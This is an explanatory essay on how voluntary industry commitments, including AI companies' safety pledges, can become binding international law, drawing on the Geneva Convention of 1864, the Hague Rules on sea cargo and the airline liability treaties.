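# How voluntary industry safety commitments can become binding international law

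## What makes a rule binding in international law, and how can a private promise become one?

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise by a company or private body that no law obliges it to make or keep. Private groups and whole industries have made such promises, or written rules and urged others to follow them, on subjects including wounded soldiers, oil spills, air crashes and pesticides. The companies that train the most capable AI models now make such promises too. Many of these texts never became anything more, but a few were incorporated, in whole or in part, into treaties, which bind governments and through them the people and companies they regulate. The Geneva Convention of 1864 began with a private committee, and the 1999 treaty on airlines' liability to passengers followed agreements among the airlines themselves. History and politics mostly explain why some private rules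 became treaty law and others did not, but that history is hard to follow without knowing international law's unusual rules about who can make a rule and whom it binds.

### Treaties, custom and soft law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is a treaty that sets out the rules about treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A convention, a protocol or a covenant can therefore be a treaty, but a document's title doesn't determine whether it is one. States later drew up the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) for agreements to which bodies such as the United Nations are parties, but neither convention covers companies.

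A treaty becomes binding in steps. Negotiators first settle the text and authenticate it. Signing usually shows that a state approves of the text and may later join, without yet obliging it to carry the treaty out. A state consents to the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because most treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified. States concluded the Vienna Convention on 23 May 1969, for example, but it did not enter into force until 27 January 1980.

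Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires each party to perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). Under Article 27, a state cannot use its own national law to excuse a breach. The general rule in Article 34 is that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. This is a serious limit when an industry can move its factories or servers to states that have declined to ratify.

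States can also owe duties that no treaty contains. Customary international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Treaties and custom overlap a good deal. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of trade treaties, describes the Convention as a codification of customary rules that already bound states, and custom still governs whatever the Convention does not regulate, according to its preamble. Custom depends chiefly on the conduct of states, so a safety practice does not become custom just because every company in an industry follows it.

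Soft law consists of written norms, such as codes, guidelines and declarations, that states or international bodies endorse without taking on a legal duty. Drafters sometimes make the lack of a duty explicit. The governments that agreed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. A 1992 statement of forest principles has "Non-Legally Binding" in its title. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gives both examples and explains that lawyers care about such texts because a declaration can, over time, change what states do and what they expect of each other, and custom or a harder agreement may follow. How far such texts have legal effects before then is hotly contested in many fields.

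### Why a company's promise stays a promise

In 1933 the government of Persia, later Iran, signed an oil concession with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, a British firm. The concession looked much like a treaty. The British government called it a convention, and Iran's parliament ratified it. It also settled a dispute that Britain had taken to the Council of the League of Nations, whose rapporteur presented the new text to the Council. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain sued at the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties that it had accepted after September 1932, so Britain needed the concession to be a treaty. Britain argued that it was both a contract with the company and an agreement between the two governments.

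In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice did not accept that the concession was a treaty, calling it "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it, and neither government could claim anything from the other under it. Placing the text in the League's records did not turn its terms into treaty terms either. The Court found by nine votes to five that it had no jurisdiction, so it never decided whether the nationalisation was lawful. Its reasoning about contracts applies even more strongly to voluntary commitments, because a promise that a company publishes on its own is further from being a treaty than a contract that a government has signed and a parliament has ratified.

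A state, by contrast, can bind itself by a public statement alone. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers said repeatedly, in a communiqué, at press conferences, on television and at the United Nations General Assembly, that France would move its tests underground and that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last. The International Court of Justice (1974) held that these statements, taken together, obliged France to hold no more atmospheric tests. The Court reasoned that a state's declaration is binding if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound. The declaration can be spoken or written, and no other state needs to offer anything in return, accept it or reply to it.

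This test is surprisingly generous, and it would be rash to conclude from it that every assurance from a minister is law. The judges themselves wrote that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly. Yet they found an undertaking in the French statements as a whole, even though Australia's own attorney-general had told his Senate that the French foreign minister's words fell "far short of an undertaking". *Word Made Law*, a scholarly comment on the judgment, suggests a possible motive. It points out that the Court chose not to decide whether the tests were illegal, and that a ruling against the nuclear powers might well have been ignored. A binding French promise made that ruling unnecessary.

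The Court treated the president's public statements as acts of the French state because of the office he held. A chief executive holds no such office, so the Court's reasoning does not extend to a company's safety pledges. If a government publicly promised other states that it would hold its companies to their pledges, and meant to bind itself, it might well owe those states a duty under that reasoning, but the companies would not.

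A treaty usually reaches a company through national law: the treaty obliges the state to pass a law, and that law obliges the company. Suppose Brandt, a maker of steam boilers in the fictional country of Arden, promises to fit a relief valve to every boiler it sells. Arden and its neighbour Belmark later conclude a treaty under which each must require such valves from the manufacturers on its territory. Both ratify, the treaty enters into force, and Arden's parliament passes a Boiler Act with inspections and fines. Brandt must now fit the valves because the Boiler Act requires it.

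If Arden never passes the act, Brandt can drop the valve without breaking any law. Arden is then in breach, and Belmark can take the matter up with Arden, though not with Brandt. Belmark's remedies are fairly limited. According to Abbott and colleagues, an injured state can complain through diplomats or through any dispute procedure both sides have accepted, ask for reparation, and retaliate within limits. Meanwhile, a boiler maker in Corvia, which did not ratify, carries on as before. Some national constitutions let courts apply certain treaty provisions directly, but in most of the cases that follow, whether a treaty's rules bind companies depends on national law.

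### Degrees of bindingness

The distinction between binding and non-binding commitments is real, but commitments of each kind vary widely. Abbott and colleagues therefore grade international commitments on three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds actors, so that the rules and procedures of international law apply to their conduct. Precision is the extent to which the rule unambiguously defines what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is the extent to which third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules. The three can vary independently, and Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least when ranking agreements overall.

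Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (not to be confused with the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties) is their example of a hard legal rule. It makes an embassy's archives and documents "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". The obligation is unconditional, and the treaty went through all the formalities of signature, ratification, entry into force and registration with the United Nations. The article is also highly precise, since it leaves no exceptions to argue over. Taken alone, it involves little delegation, because it gives no court or agency the power to apply the rule.

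OpenAI made a corporate pledge at its founding in 2015, when it set itself up as a non-profit and announced that this status would let it "benefit humanity as a whole", free from any need to generate a financial return. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) recounts that, as the cost of training its models rose, the company announced a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 so that it could spend more on computing power and staff. It also describes how the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days he was back and the board was being replaced. The pledge scores low on every measure in the scale of Abbott and colleagues. It created no obligation in international law, and "benefit humanity" is too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept its word. The pledge itself also gave no outside body the authority to interpret it or settle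 disputes about it.

| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding pledge (2015) | Low | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Article 24 on diplomatic archives | High | High | Low |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |

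Abbott and colleagues graded the Helsinki, Montreal and trade agreements; the grades in the other two rows apply their definitions. A company could write a much more precise pledge than OpenAI's, with thresholds and dates, and earn grades close to those in the Helsinki row. It could also invite outside auditors and score somewhat higher on delegation. But it cannot create an obligation under international law on its own.

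These grades don't measure how strict a rule is or whether anyone obeys it. A declaration with no legal force can have the same content as a binding treaty, which is why a private text can become part of a treaty with its wording largely intact. It can also lose its substance in the process, and many binding treaties require little. The labour agreement attached to the North American free trade treaty requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards" but leaves the details to them. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty version of a strict voluntary rule may therefore require less of a company than the rule it has followed for years.

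Negotiators often choose such softness deliberately. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) finds that states, firms and activists often prefer less stringent obligations, vaguer rules or weaker delegation. Precise wording makes a rule harder in one sense, but *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that it may also indicate a low level of delegation, since a body that applies exact rules has little left to decide. At the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion.

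International rules that start soft can harden later. In 1985 states concluded a convention to protect the ozone layer that was binding but mostly general, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed rules. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether international rules generally harden over time. They mention fields where little changed, and one, exchange rates, where the rules seem to have become softer.

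### Four routes from promise to treaty

A private rule can become binding in four main ways. States can adopt a text that private people drafted, as they did with the Geneva Convention of 1864. They can conclude a treaty that replaces an agreement among companies, as the 1999 treaty did with the airlines' agreements on compensation for passengers. Governments can endorse a voluntary code as soft law and later make some of it binding, as they did with the international code of conduct on pesticides. Or a national parliament can write industry practice into its own law, and a treaty can then extend that law to other states, as happened with the load line, the mark on a hull that shows how deep the ship may safely sit in the water.

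A real case may follow more than one of the four routes, but every route needs a sponsor state, meaning a government that takes up the private proposal and calls other governments to negotiate on it. Companies cannot convene a treaty conference themselves, and existing forums give them little room to take part. Chesterman describes international organisations such as the United Nations as often ill-suited to the direct participation of private companies, and often strongly opposed to it. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, is soft law. It calls on governments, and others only "where applicable", to avoid AI systems that put human rights at undue risk, and it merely encourages the private sector to obey international and national laws that already apply.

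## How did a private committee's proposal become the Geneva Convention of 1864?

The Geneva Convention of 1864 came five years after the battle that prompted it and less than two years after the book that proposed a treaty.

On 24 June 1859, the Austrian army fought the allied armies of France and Piedmont-Sardinia near Solferino, in northern Italy. Bugnion (2012), in *Birth of an idea*, puts the toll at 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded. The French army had four veterinary surgeons for every thousand horses but only one doctor for every thousand men. Its quartermaster-general reported that it took six days to bring 10,212 wounded soldiers in from the field.

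Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, had travelled to Italy to ask the French emperor, Napoleon III, to save his indebted company in Algeria. He ended up nursing men wounded in the Battle of Solferino for three days and nights in the nearby town of Castiglione, which more than 9,000 of them had reached. Late in 1862 he published *A Memory of Solferino* at his own expense and sent it to sovereigns, ministers and generals across Europe. In it he proposed that each country form a society of trained volunteers in peacetime to care for the wounded in war, and that governments agree on an international principle, set down in a convention, as a basis for those societies. Without such an agreement, the volunteers would be of little use, since an army could shoot at them or seize their supplies.

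### The conference of 1863

Dunant had no plan for carrying out either idea. Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a local charity called the Geneva Public Welfare Society, supplied one. The Society's executive turned him down in December 1862. In January he asked only that the Society submit Dunant's ideas to a welfare congress in Berlin that September, and the executive agreed. On 9 February 1863 the Society appointed five men to draft the submission: Dunant, Moynier, General Guillaume-Henri Dufour, and the doctors Louis Appia and Théodore Maunoir. At their first meeting, eight days later, they declared themselves a permanent international committee, which went well beyond their assignment. The committee later took the name International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

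The committee almost left the treaty out of its proposal. Bugnion infers from the minutes of that first meeting that only Dunant supported it. When the Berlin congress fell through, the committee called a conference in Geneva, and the draft it circulated on 1 September dealt only with relief societies. Two weeks later Dunant, who was at a statisticians' congress in Berlin, had a second circular printed in the committee's name without asking his colleagues. It proposed that armies treat each other's medical staff as neutral, so that neither side would attack them or hold them prisoner. When Dunant got home, Moynier told him, "We thought you were asking the impossible".

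Thirty-six people met in Geneva from 26 to 29 October 1863. Eighteen were delegates from fourteen governments, with instructions only to listen and report back. Six others represented charitable organisations, seven came as private individuals, and five were the committee's own members. The French delegates wanted no civilians on the battlefield, and one of them, Dr Boudier, insisted that the army needed mules to collect its wounded.

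Moynier had not planned to discuss neutrality. Johan Christian Basting, a Dutch army doctor who had helped Dunant in Berlin, asked Moynier when the debate on it would begin, and told the meeting that this subject interested governments most. The military doctors present knew how many medical staff died in battle. Those deaths helped neither side, because the victims were not combatants.

The conference adopted ten resolutions on relief societies, but on neutrality it only made recommendations to governments, because nobody there had the power to commit a state. A committee in Belgium could recruit nurses and store bandages without a treaty, provided its government did not object, but only a state could promise that its army would spare the enemy's hospitals. Russia's war minister, General Milyutin, had advised the meeting by letter to avoid international law and leave it to governments. Bugnion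 (2009), in *From Solferino to the Birth of Contemporary International Humanitarian Law*, thinks the delegates were right that only a diplomatic conference could decide the matter.

### Finding a sponsor state

The committee now needed delegates with authority to sign for their states, known as plenipotentiaries, and it did not think a private association could summon them. Dunant wanted France, then the leading power on the continent, to sponsor the conference, while Moynier and Dufour preferred Switzerland. The committee wrote to Napoleon III in May 1864. His foreign minister promised French support but replied that diplomatic custom required the Swiss government to send the invitations, since the conference would meet on Swiss soil. The official records do not show whether France had other motives, but Bugnion suggests that it may have been reluctant to attach itself to an uncertain venture,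 or may have thought a permanently neutral country better placed to propose neutrality for doctors.

The French imperial administration and the army both opposed the committee's plans, but the emperor backed them. Bugnion thinks Dufour's influence probably explains why. Dufour had commanded the Swiss military school where the future emperor, Louis-Napoleon, trained as an officer, and the two men kept in touch for the rest of the emperor's life. Few private groups have a member with such close ties to a ruler, which makes the case harder to generalise from.

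On 6 June 1864 the Swiss government invited every government in Europe, and those of the United States, Brazil and Mexico, to a conference. It enclosed a draft convention that Moynier and Dufour had written. Both men attended as Swiss delegates, and Dufour chaired the conference. The other committee members, including Dunant, could watch but not speak or vote. Switzerland's sponsorship got the invitations answered and allowed two members of a private committee to take part as representatives of a state.

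The committee had also collected evidence that its ideas could work. When Prussia and Austria invaded Denmark in February 1864, it sent one observer to each side. It published their reports with an article on volunteer relief in the American Civil War and a study of four older treaties, from before the French Revolution, that had protected field hospitals. A German doctor later listed 291 agreements of this kind, the most recent from 1800. The committee's members had known nothing of this practice when they began, but it helped them answer the charge that their ideas were unrealistic.

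The conference sat from 8 to 22 August 1864. Sixteen states attended, by Bugnion's count, and delegates from twelve signed the *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded in Armies*: Baden, Belgium, Denmark, France, Hesse, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Prussia, Spain, Switzerland and Württemberg. These twelve are the "dozen countries" that adopted the treaty in a short history by the ICRC.

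Bugnion lists nine governments that had ratified the convention within four months, counting Sweden and Norway, which shared a king, as one. Prussia had not yet ratified. The United States became a party only in 1882, according to EBSCO's *Red Cross Convention Is Signed*.

### What survived from 1863

The conference adopted the committee's draft without major alterations, according to Bernard and Quintin, in *Governing Armed Conflicts*. The larger changes came between the texts of 1863 and the treaty of 1864. ("Ambulances" in both meant field hospitals and other mobile medical units.)

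| Conference of October 1863 | Convention of August 1864 |
|---|---|
| A relief committee in each country, with rules on its work (most of the ten resolutions) | No mention |
| Government support for these committees (recommendation A) | No mention |
| Neutrality of ambulances and military hospitals (B) | Article 1, as long as they hold sick or wounded and no military force occupies them |
| Neutrality of official medical staff (B) | Articles 2 and 3, while they are on duty; under enemy occupation they may carry on working or rejoin their own army |
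| Neutrality of volunteer medical staff (B) | No mention |
| Neutrality of local people who help the wounded (B) | Article 5, with relief from billeting and some war taxes for those who take wounded soldiers in |
| Neutrality of the wounded themselves (B) | Article 6: armies must care for them whatever their nation, and send home those unfit to fight again |
| A common sign and flag (C); a red cross armlet for volunteers (resolution 8) | Article 7: a red cross on white for both, with the army deciding who gets an armlet |

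The treaty does not mention Dunant's volunteer societies, the subject of all ten resolutions. The French delegates said they had no authority to sign a text that mentioned volunteer nurses, but other delegations wanted to protect the volunteers. The conference compromised by counting volunteers who followed an army as part of its medical service, since they would be under military discipline. In practice this gave them the same protection, but Bugnion points out that it left the societies with no independent legal status. Neutrality, which the committee had left off its own agenda a year earlier, became the core of the treaty.

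The Convention was binding and, for its time, fairly precise, but it delegated very little authority to third parties. Article 8 left the details of implementation to the commanders-in-chief of the warring armies. The treaty created no court or inspectors and set no penalties for breaking it.

### Why did governments agree?

One explanation is that governments gained a good deal and gave up little militarily. The Swiss delegates reported afterwards that they had no opposing interests to reconcile, which they thought rare at a diplomatic congress. Before 1864, army doctors in retreat had to choose between abandoning their patients and being taken prisoner. During the Italian campaign, the French side locked captured Austrian doctors in the citadel at Milan, where they could treat nobody. Armies also kept their hospitals out of range of enemy guns, and at Solferino the nearest advanced hospitals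 were at Brescia, more than twelve miles away. A mutual promise could ease these problems for both sides without requiring any army to give up a weapon or a tactic. The conference left out a proposal on volunteer nurses, which bothered the French army.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the timing. Armies had much the same reasons to protect hospitals in 1815 or 1855, and no such treaty followed. Bugnion's history suggests that governments had less material interest in their wounded by then than in the eighteenth century. Professional soldiers had been expensive to recruit and train, so kings had a financial reason to employ good surgeons. After the French Revolution introduced conscription, armies could replace their losses with new recruits, and they let their medical services decline. Generals also dropped the custom of agreeing before a battle where each side's medical posts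 would stand. Europe was mostly at peace from 1815 to 1854, which explains part of the delay. Still, states revived the protection of medical posts, in a stronger form, when wounded soldiers were cheaper to replace than they had been in the eighteenth century.

In *National Interests in International Society*, the political scientist Martha Finnemore examines how states come to know what they want, with a chapter on the Red Cross and the Geneva Conventions. In her essay *Rules of War and Wars of Rules*, she argues that interests and practical usefulness do not fully explain why states adopted the first Convention. She treats war as a cultural institution, shaped by societies' shared and changing ideas about the right way to fight, and attributes the Red Cross's success to its cultural setting. If she is right, the committee's campaign helped shape what governments wanted.

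The events of 1863 give her argument mixed support. Army doctors were asking for neutrality while most of the committee still thought it impossible, which suggests that demand already existed. But army doctors did not decide policy, and the French army, which had just seen what happened at Solferino, opposed the project. Interests explain well what the treaty includes and omits, but less well why it came in 1864 or why an emperor went against his own army's advice. Dunant's book and Dufour's friendship probably mattered more there.

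Florence Nightingale, the British nurse who became famous in the Crimean War of 1854–56, objected to the relief societies. In a letter to Dunant that Bernard and Quintin quote, she argued that such a society would take over duties that belonged to governments, and that relieving governments of them "would make war more easy". Dr Rutherford, the British delegate in 1863, similarly argued for reforming army medical services instead. Britain had already reformed its own after the Crimean War, and Bugnion judges that it was the only country then with a medical corps worthy of the name.

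The treaty partly met her objection, because it placed duties on armies and none on charities. But it did not require governments to pay for enough doctors, so a state could still rely on volunteers to make up the shortage. The same worry applies to any voluntary scheme that does work a government could have required by law.

### Rules for one army, and the first test of the treaty

The United States took a different approach during its civil war. On 24 April 1863 President Lincoln issued General Orders No. 100, a set of instructions for the Union armies that the lawyer Francis Lieber had drafted. The Lieber Code regulated the detention of prisoners and put some limits on how the armies fought. A government can issue such a code quickly, since no other state has to agree to it, and its soldiers are bound through the ordinary chain of command. But the enemy has no promise to rely on, and the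 government can withdraw the code.

Bernard and Quintin argue that national codes like Lieber's did not last because they were written for particular events and depended on one side's commitment. The eighteenth-century hospital agreements had bound both sides but often lapsed when the fighting ended. The Convention of 1864 bound its parties in peacetime and covered future wars.

According to Bugnion, the Convention first applied in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71. The national relief societies were bitterly hostile to each other from the first days of the war, although Moynier had written in July 1870 that they cared as much for wounded foreigners as for their own countrymen. Postal and diplomatic links between the two countries broke down, so the French and German societies asked the committee in Geneva to carry their messages, and the governments soon did the same.

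The founders expected states to feel honour-bound to obey the treaty, and they planned to dissolve the committee once the treaty was signed. Bugnion counts these hopes among their illusions. The committee survived because the war gave it work that the Convention had not assigned to it. In 1872 Moynier proposed an international court to try people suspected of war crimes, and Bernard and Quintin credit him as the first to do so. States did not create such a court then, but they kept the treaty and revised it in 1906, 1929 and 1949.

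### The proposals that failed in 1929 and passed in 1949

A terrible event like the Battle of Solferino does not always produce a treaty. The Crimean War, only a few years before Solferino, led Britain to reform its own medical services but did not lead to a treaty. The two world wars are a better test of whether a terrible event is enough, because governments considered the same two proposals after each. One was to extend the Geneva rules to civilians, which the Red Cross movement had called for in resolutions of 1921, 1923 and 1925. The other was to set some rules for civil wars.

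In 1929, governments rejected both protection for civilians and rules for civil wars (Lowe, 2014, *Humanitarian Rights and National Sovereignty*). This was after a world war with heavy violence against civilians, the Armenian genocide, and a series of revolutions and civil wars. They accepted both in 1949. One of that year's four conventions protects civilians, and it later served as the model for Microsoft's proposed Digital Geneva Convention. For civil wars, Article 3 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) sets minimum rules that bind each party to a conflict "not of an international character".

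Lowe argues that the crucial difference was how the ICRC and similar organisations viewed the state, not the scale of the violence. In the 1920s they wanted humanitarian limits on the state but still saw it as basically a force for good. By the late 1940s they saw the modern state as inherently violent, and they rethought how humanitarian principles should apply to it. Lowe attributes this change partly to the Second World War, so catastrophe is still part of the explanation.

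Boyd van Dijk (2022), in *Preparing for War*, puts more weight on power. He blames the Great Powers' opposition for delaying the ICRC's interwar proposals on civilians for decades, and he disputes the familiar account that shock at Nazi atrocities produced the 1949 conventions. If shock had been decisive, the governments that had suffered most from a practice should have been the keenest to ban it. But Britain condoned indiscriminate bombing despite the Blitz, and some European countries that had been occupied refused to ban the death penalty. The Soviet Union pressed for wider protection of civilians partly because it hoped to curb American air power.

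Holocaust survivors had proposed that people persecuted by their own state, such as German Jews, should count as victims of war. The ICRC removed this proposal from its list of priorities because it feared losing the support of the Great Powers, and it considered abandoning the separate convention on civilians several times. Britain and the United States seriously considered not ratifying that convention because of its stricter rules for occupying armies.

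Two conferences are a small sample, and much besides the scale of the killing changed between 1929 and 1949. The comparison is good evidence that a catastrophe is not enough to make governments act, since the first one did not move them on either point. It is much weaker evidence that the treaties of 1949 would have come without the second catastrophe. Van Dijk himself notes that the delegates had to appear responsive when victims of occupation demanded a ban on practices such as hostage-taking. By then the ICRC had spent more than twenty years on protecting civilians, so governments that wanted to respond could build on its work.

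## How did rules written for shipping contracts and airline tickets become treaties?

Unlike the members of the Geneva committee, shipowners and airlines wrote rules about money they would owe themselves, for ruined cargo and dead passengers. They offered these rules to customers as contract terms, and states later put much of the content into two treaties, the Brussels Convention of 1924 on sea cargo and the Montreal Convention of 1999 on air travel. In both industries, the companies offered better terms when governments were threatening to act without them.

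### The Hague Rules of 1921

A shipowner issues a bill of lading to someone sending goods by sea. It acknowledges receipt of the cargo and sets out the terms of carriage, including who bears the loss if the goods arrive ruined. In the early nineteenth century, the law of the main seafaring countries put most of that loss on the shipowner. According to Sturley's *The 2024 Berlingieri Lecture* (2024), a history of the Hague Rules, an owner could avoid liability only by proving that the loss came from one of four causes, such as an act of God or the shipper's fault, and that the owner's negligence had not contributed.

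British courts let shippers and shipowners agree to free the carrier from almost all liability, even for its own negligence, which US federal courts would not allow. Shipowners made full use of this in their bills of lading. In a 1923 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, the Lord Chancellor said shippers complained of losing their remedy through conditions they had not properly read or understood. Reading the conditions more carefully would not have helped much. On routes where shipping lines used common terms, a shipper could either accept their bill or have his cargo refused, according to one speaker in CMI's *The Travaux Préparatoires of the Hague and Hague-Visby Rules*, a collection of the drafting records.

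The International Law Association, a private body, tried to fix this by agreement. In 1882 it published a model bill of lading, which never won general acceptance. In 1885 it published a set of rules that parties could adopt by mentioning them in their bills, but the rules proved unworkable and the Association rescinded them two years later.

National legislatures made more progress. The US Harter Act of 1893 required shipowners to use due diligence to make their ships seaworthy and stopped them from contracting out of some of their liabilities. In return, an owner who had used due diligence was not liable for damage caused by errors in navigating or managing the ship. New Zealand copied the act's main provisions in 1903. Australia passed a stricter law in 1904 that imposed an absolute duty to provide a seaworthy ship, and Canada followed in 1910 with a law that also limited the carrier's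 liability for each package. *The UNCITRAL Draft Convention on Carriage of Goods by Sea (Part I)* (Sweeney, 1975) points out that cargo interests were stronger than shipowning interests in all three countries.

A British shipping line trading with New York, Sydney and Montreal now had to work under three different statutes. Sturley argues that such conflicts gave carriers a growing reason to want one international rule. The decisive push came in the summer of 1921, when the British Empire's Imperial Conference committed every government present, including Britain's, to introduce legislation on bills of lading. British shipowners had long been the main obstacle to an international law, but once they expected regulation at home, they wanted their foreign competitors to face it too.

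That September, the International Law Association met at The Hague and, after four days of argument between carriers and cargo interests, unanimously adopted the Hague Rules. The draft followed the Canadian Act. Its two main authors were Sir Norman Hill, for the carriers, and James McConechy, for the cargo owners. The rules applied only if the parties wrote them into a bill of lading, and shipowners hoped that adopting them voluntarily would hold off legislation. The Otago Daily Times' *International Shipping* (1921) reported at the time that a wish to escape threatened laws would probably influence the shipping companies. This tactic, the use of voluntary rules by an industry to prevent or weaken binding ones, is known as pre-emption. (In US law the word also means federal law overriding state law.)

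### Why the voluntary rules gave way to a treaty

The shipowners' attempt to pre-empt legislation failed within about a year. British shippers objected mainly that the rules were voluntary, since a line that had always dictated its own terms could decline to use them. The shippers also had little reason to wait and see whether the rules would spread. The government had already promised them a law, and the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible, announced that it was ready to introduce a bill like the Canadian Act. Sturley gives no figures for how many lines used the 1921 rules, so we can't tell from his history whether more would have adopted them with time.

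Shipowners then worked to shape the legislation they had failed to prevent. Hill negotiated a compromise text with Andrew Marvel Jackson, legal adviser to a federation of British traders. The Comité Maritime International (CMI), a private association of maritime lawyers, insurers and shipowners, revised it at a meeting in London in October 1922 and put it into a form that states could adopt. Six days after the meeting ended, a diplomatic conference opened in Brussels.

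Belgium was the sponsor state. The CMI had first persuaded its government to host such a conference in 1905, and the chairman in 1922, Louis Franck, was both the CMI's president and a member of the Belgian government. Almost all the delegates from the major maritime countries had attended the London meeting as individuals and, unsurprisingly, they made few changes. Many delegates had no instructions from their governments, so the conference did not conclude the treaty until 25 August 1924.

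The treaty made the rules compulsory for the trade it covered, and a clause that cut the carrier's duties below them had no effect. But shipowners kept much of what they had gained in the drafting of the voluntary rules. Sweeney judges that their lawyers had the greater influence on that drafting, where they changed the burden of proof in disaster cases and spelled out a long list of defences.

Some British judges thought compulsion unnecessary. Lord Sumner told the House of Lords in 1923 that shipowners and merchants had voluntarily adopted the York-Antwerp Rules, which govern how everyone with property on a voyage shares the cost of a sacrifice made to save it. Those rules had worked for decades without a statute. Rules on cargo liability probably differ in who pays. A merchant might gain from the York-Antwerp Rules on one voyage and lose on the next, so both sides benefit from a settled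 method, whereas stricter liability for cargo always costs the shipowner, at least until freight rates adjust.

Sumner also worried that British owners would risk a fine of up to £100 for each non-compliant bill, while foreign rivals bringing goods into Britain would not. The worry was reasonable, since Britain passed its act three weeks before the treaty was concluded, and in October the minister responsible told the Commons that he knew of no other country that had adopted the rules (Hansard, 1924). The Convention entered into force on 2 June 1931, according to the published text of *The Hague Rules* (1924). By then the US Congress had considered eight bills and passed none. A few US shippers were holding out for better terms, and Congress would not act on such a technical subject while any affected group seriously objected.

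In the early 1930s some British shipowners campaigned to repeal their country's act because the rest of the world had not followed. The United States legislated in 1936. Within two years Canada, France, Italy, Germany, Poland and the Nordic countries had joined, and most of the world's shipping operated under the rules. The Great Depression caused some of the delay by crowding the subject out of Congress, but governments were also waiting for each other. Italy postponed ratification until other countries committed, and France discussed doing the same.

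### The Warsaw limit and the airlines' answer to it

In aviation, a treaty came first. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made airlines liable for the death or injury of international passengers in most accidents, without requiring the passenger to prove negligence. An airline could escape liability under Article 20(1) by proving that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage. The Convention also capped what a passenger's family could recover at 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300, unless the airline was guilty of wilful misconduct. The United States joined on 29 October 1934, according to *The Time Has Come* (2002), a history of the liability rules.

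The US government came to see the cap as far too low. In 1955 it persuaded other states to double the cap in the Hague Protocol (unconnected with the Hague Rules), but the new limit of $16,600 was still too low to be politically acceptable in the United States, which did not ratify the protocol. On 15 November 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention in six months. Its only stated reason was the low limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983* (1985).

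The United States withdrew the notice on 13 May 1966, two days before it would have taken effect, because the airlines had offered to accept higher liability. Under the Montreal Agreement, the major carriers serving the United States accepted liability for up to $75,000 of proven damages per passenger on flights to or from the country, whether or not they had been negligent. The Warsaw Convention let an airline and a passenger agree on a higher limit by "special contract", so the airlines could do this by changing the terms of their tickets, without states having to ratify anything new.

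McGilchrist writes in *Notices in the Passenger Ticket* that the US government demanded the agreement in return for staying in the Convention. The carriers that joined were those that wanted to keep flying to the United States, so the agreement was voluntary in legal form but less so in practice. The US government even insisted that the notice on the ticket be printed in ten-point type, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice (1987).

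Over the next three decades, governments tried and failed to replace the cap themselves. A 1971 protocol offered up to $100,000 without proof of negligence but made that limit unbreakable, even for wilful misconduct. Negotiators carried its terms into a 1975 protocol, which the US Senate declined to approve in the early 1980s, largely because of concern about accepting any limit at all. A later attempt to pair the 1975 protocol with unlimited extra insurance also failed. *Convention for International Carriage by Air* (2000), the US Senate's file on the 1999 treaty, sets out this history.

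In 1992 Japan's airlines waived the cap in their own contracts. In 1995 the aviation journalist O'Toole reported that other carriers' limits still ranged from $10,000 to around $150,000. That June, a conference held in Washington by the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, recommended a new limit of $350,000. But the US government signalled that it would oppose any limit on its citizens' rights. On 31 October twelve major carriers signed an agreement with no limit. By June 2000, 122 airlines, representing more than 90% of the industry, had signed.

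States adopted the Montreal Convention on 28 May 1999, and it entered into force in November 2003. Its amounts are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit the International Monetary Fund defines from a basket of currencies. The later figures in the table come from two International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) documents, *2019 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2019) and *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). ICAO is a United Nations agency that some people now propose as a model for governing AI.

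| Date | Instrument | Amount per passenger for death or injury | Effect of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Warsaw Convention | 125,000 gold francs (about US$8,300) | Cap |
| 1955 | Hague Protocol | 250,000 gold francs (about US$16,600) | Cap |
| 1966 | Montreal Agreement, US routes only | US$75,000 | Cap, payable without negligence |
| 1992 | Japanese airlines' waiver | No limit | No cap |
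| 1995 | IATA Intercarrier Agreement | No limit | No cap |
| 1999 | Montreal Convention | 100,000 SDR (about US$135,000) | Threshold, with no cap above it |
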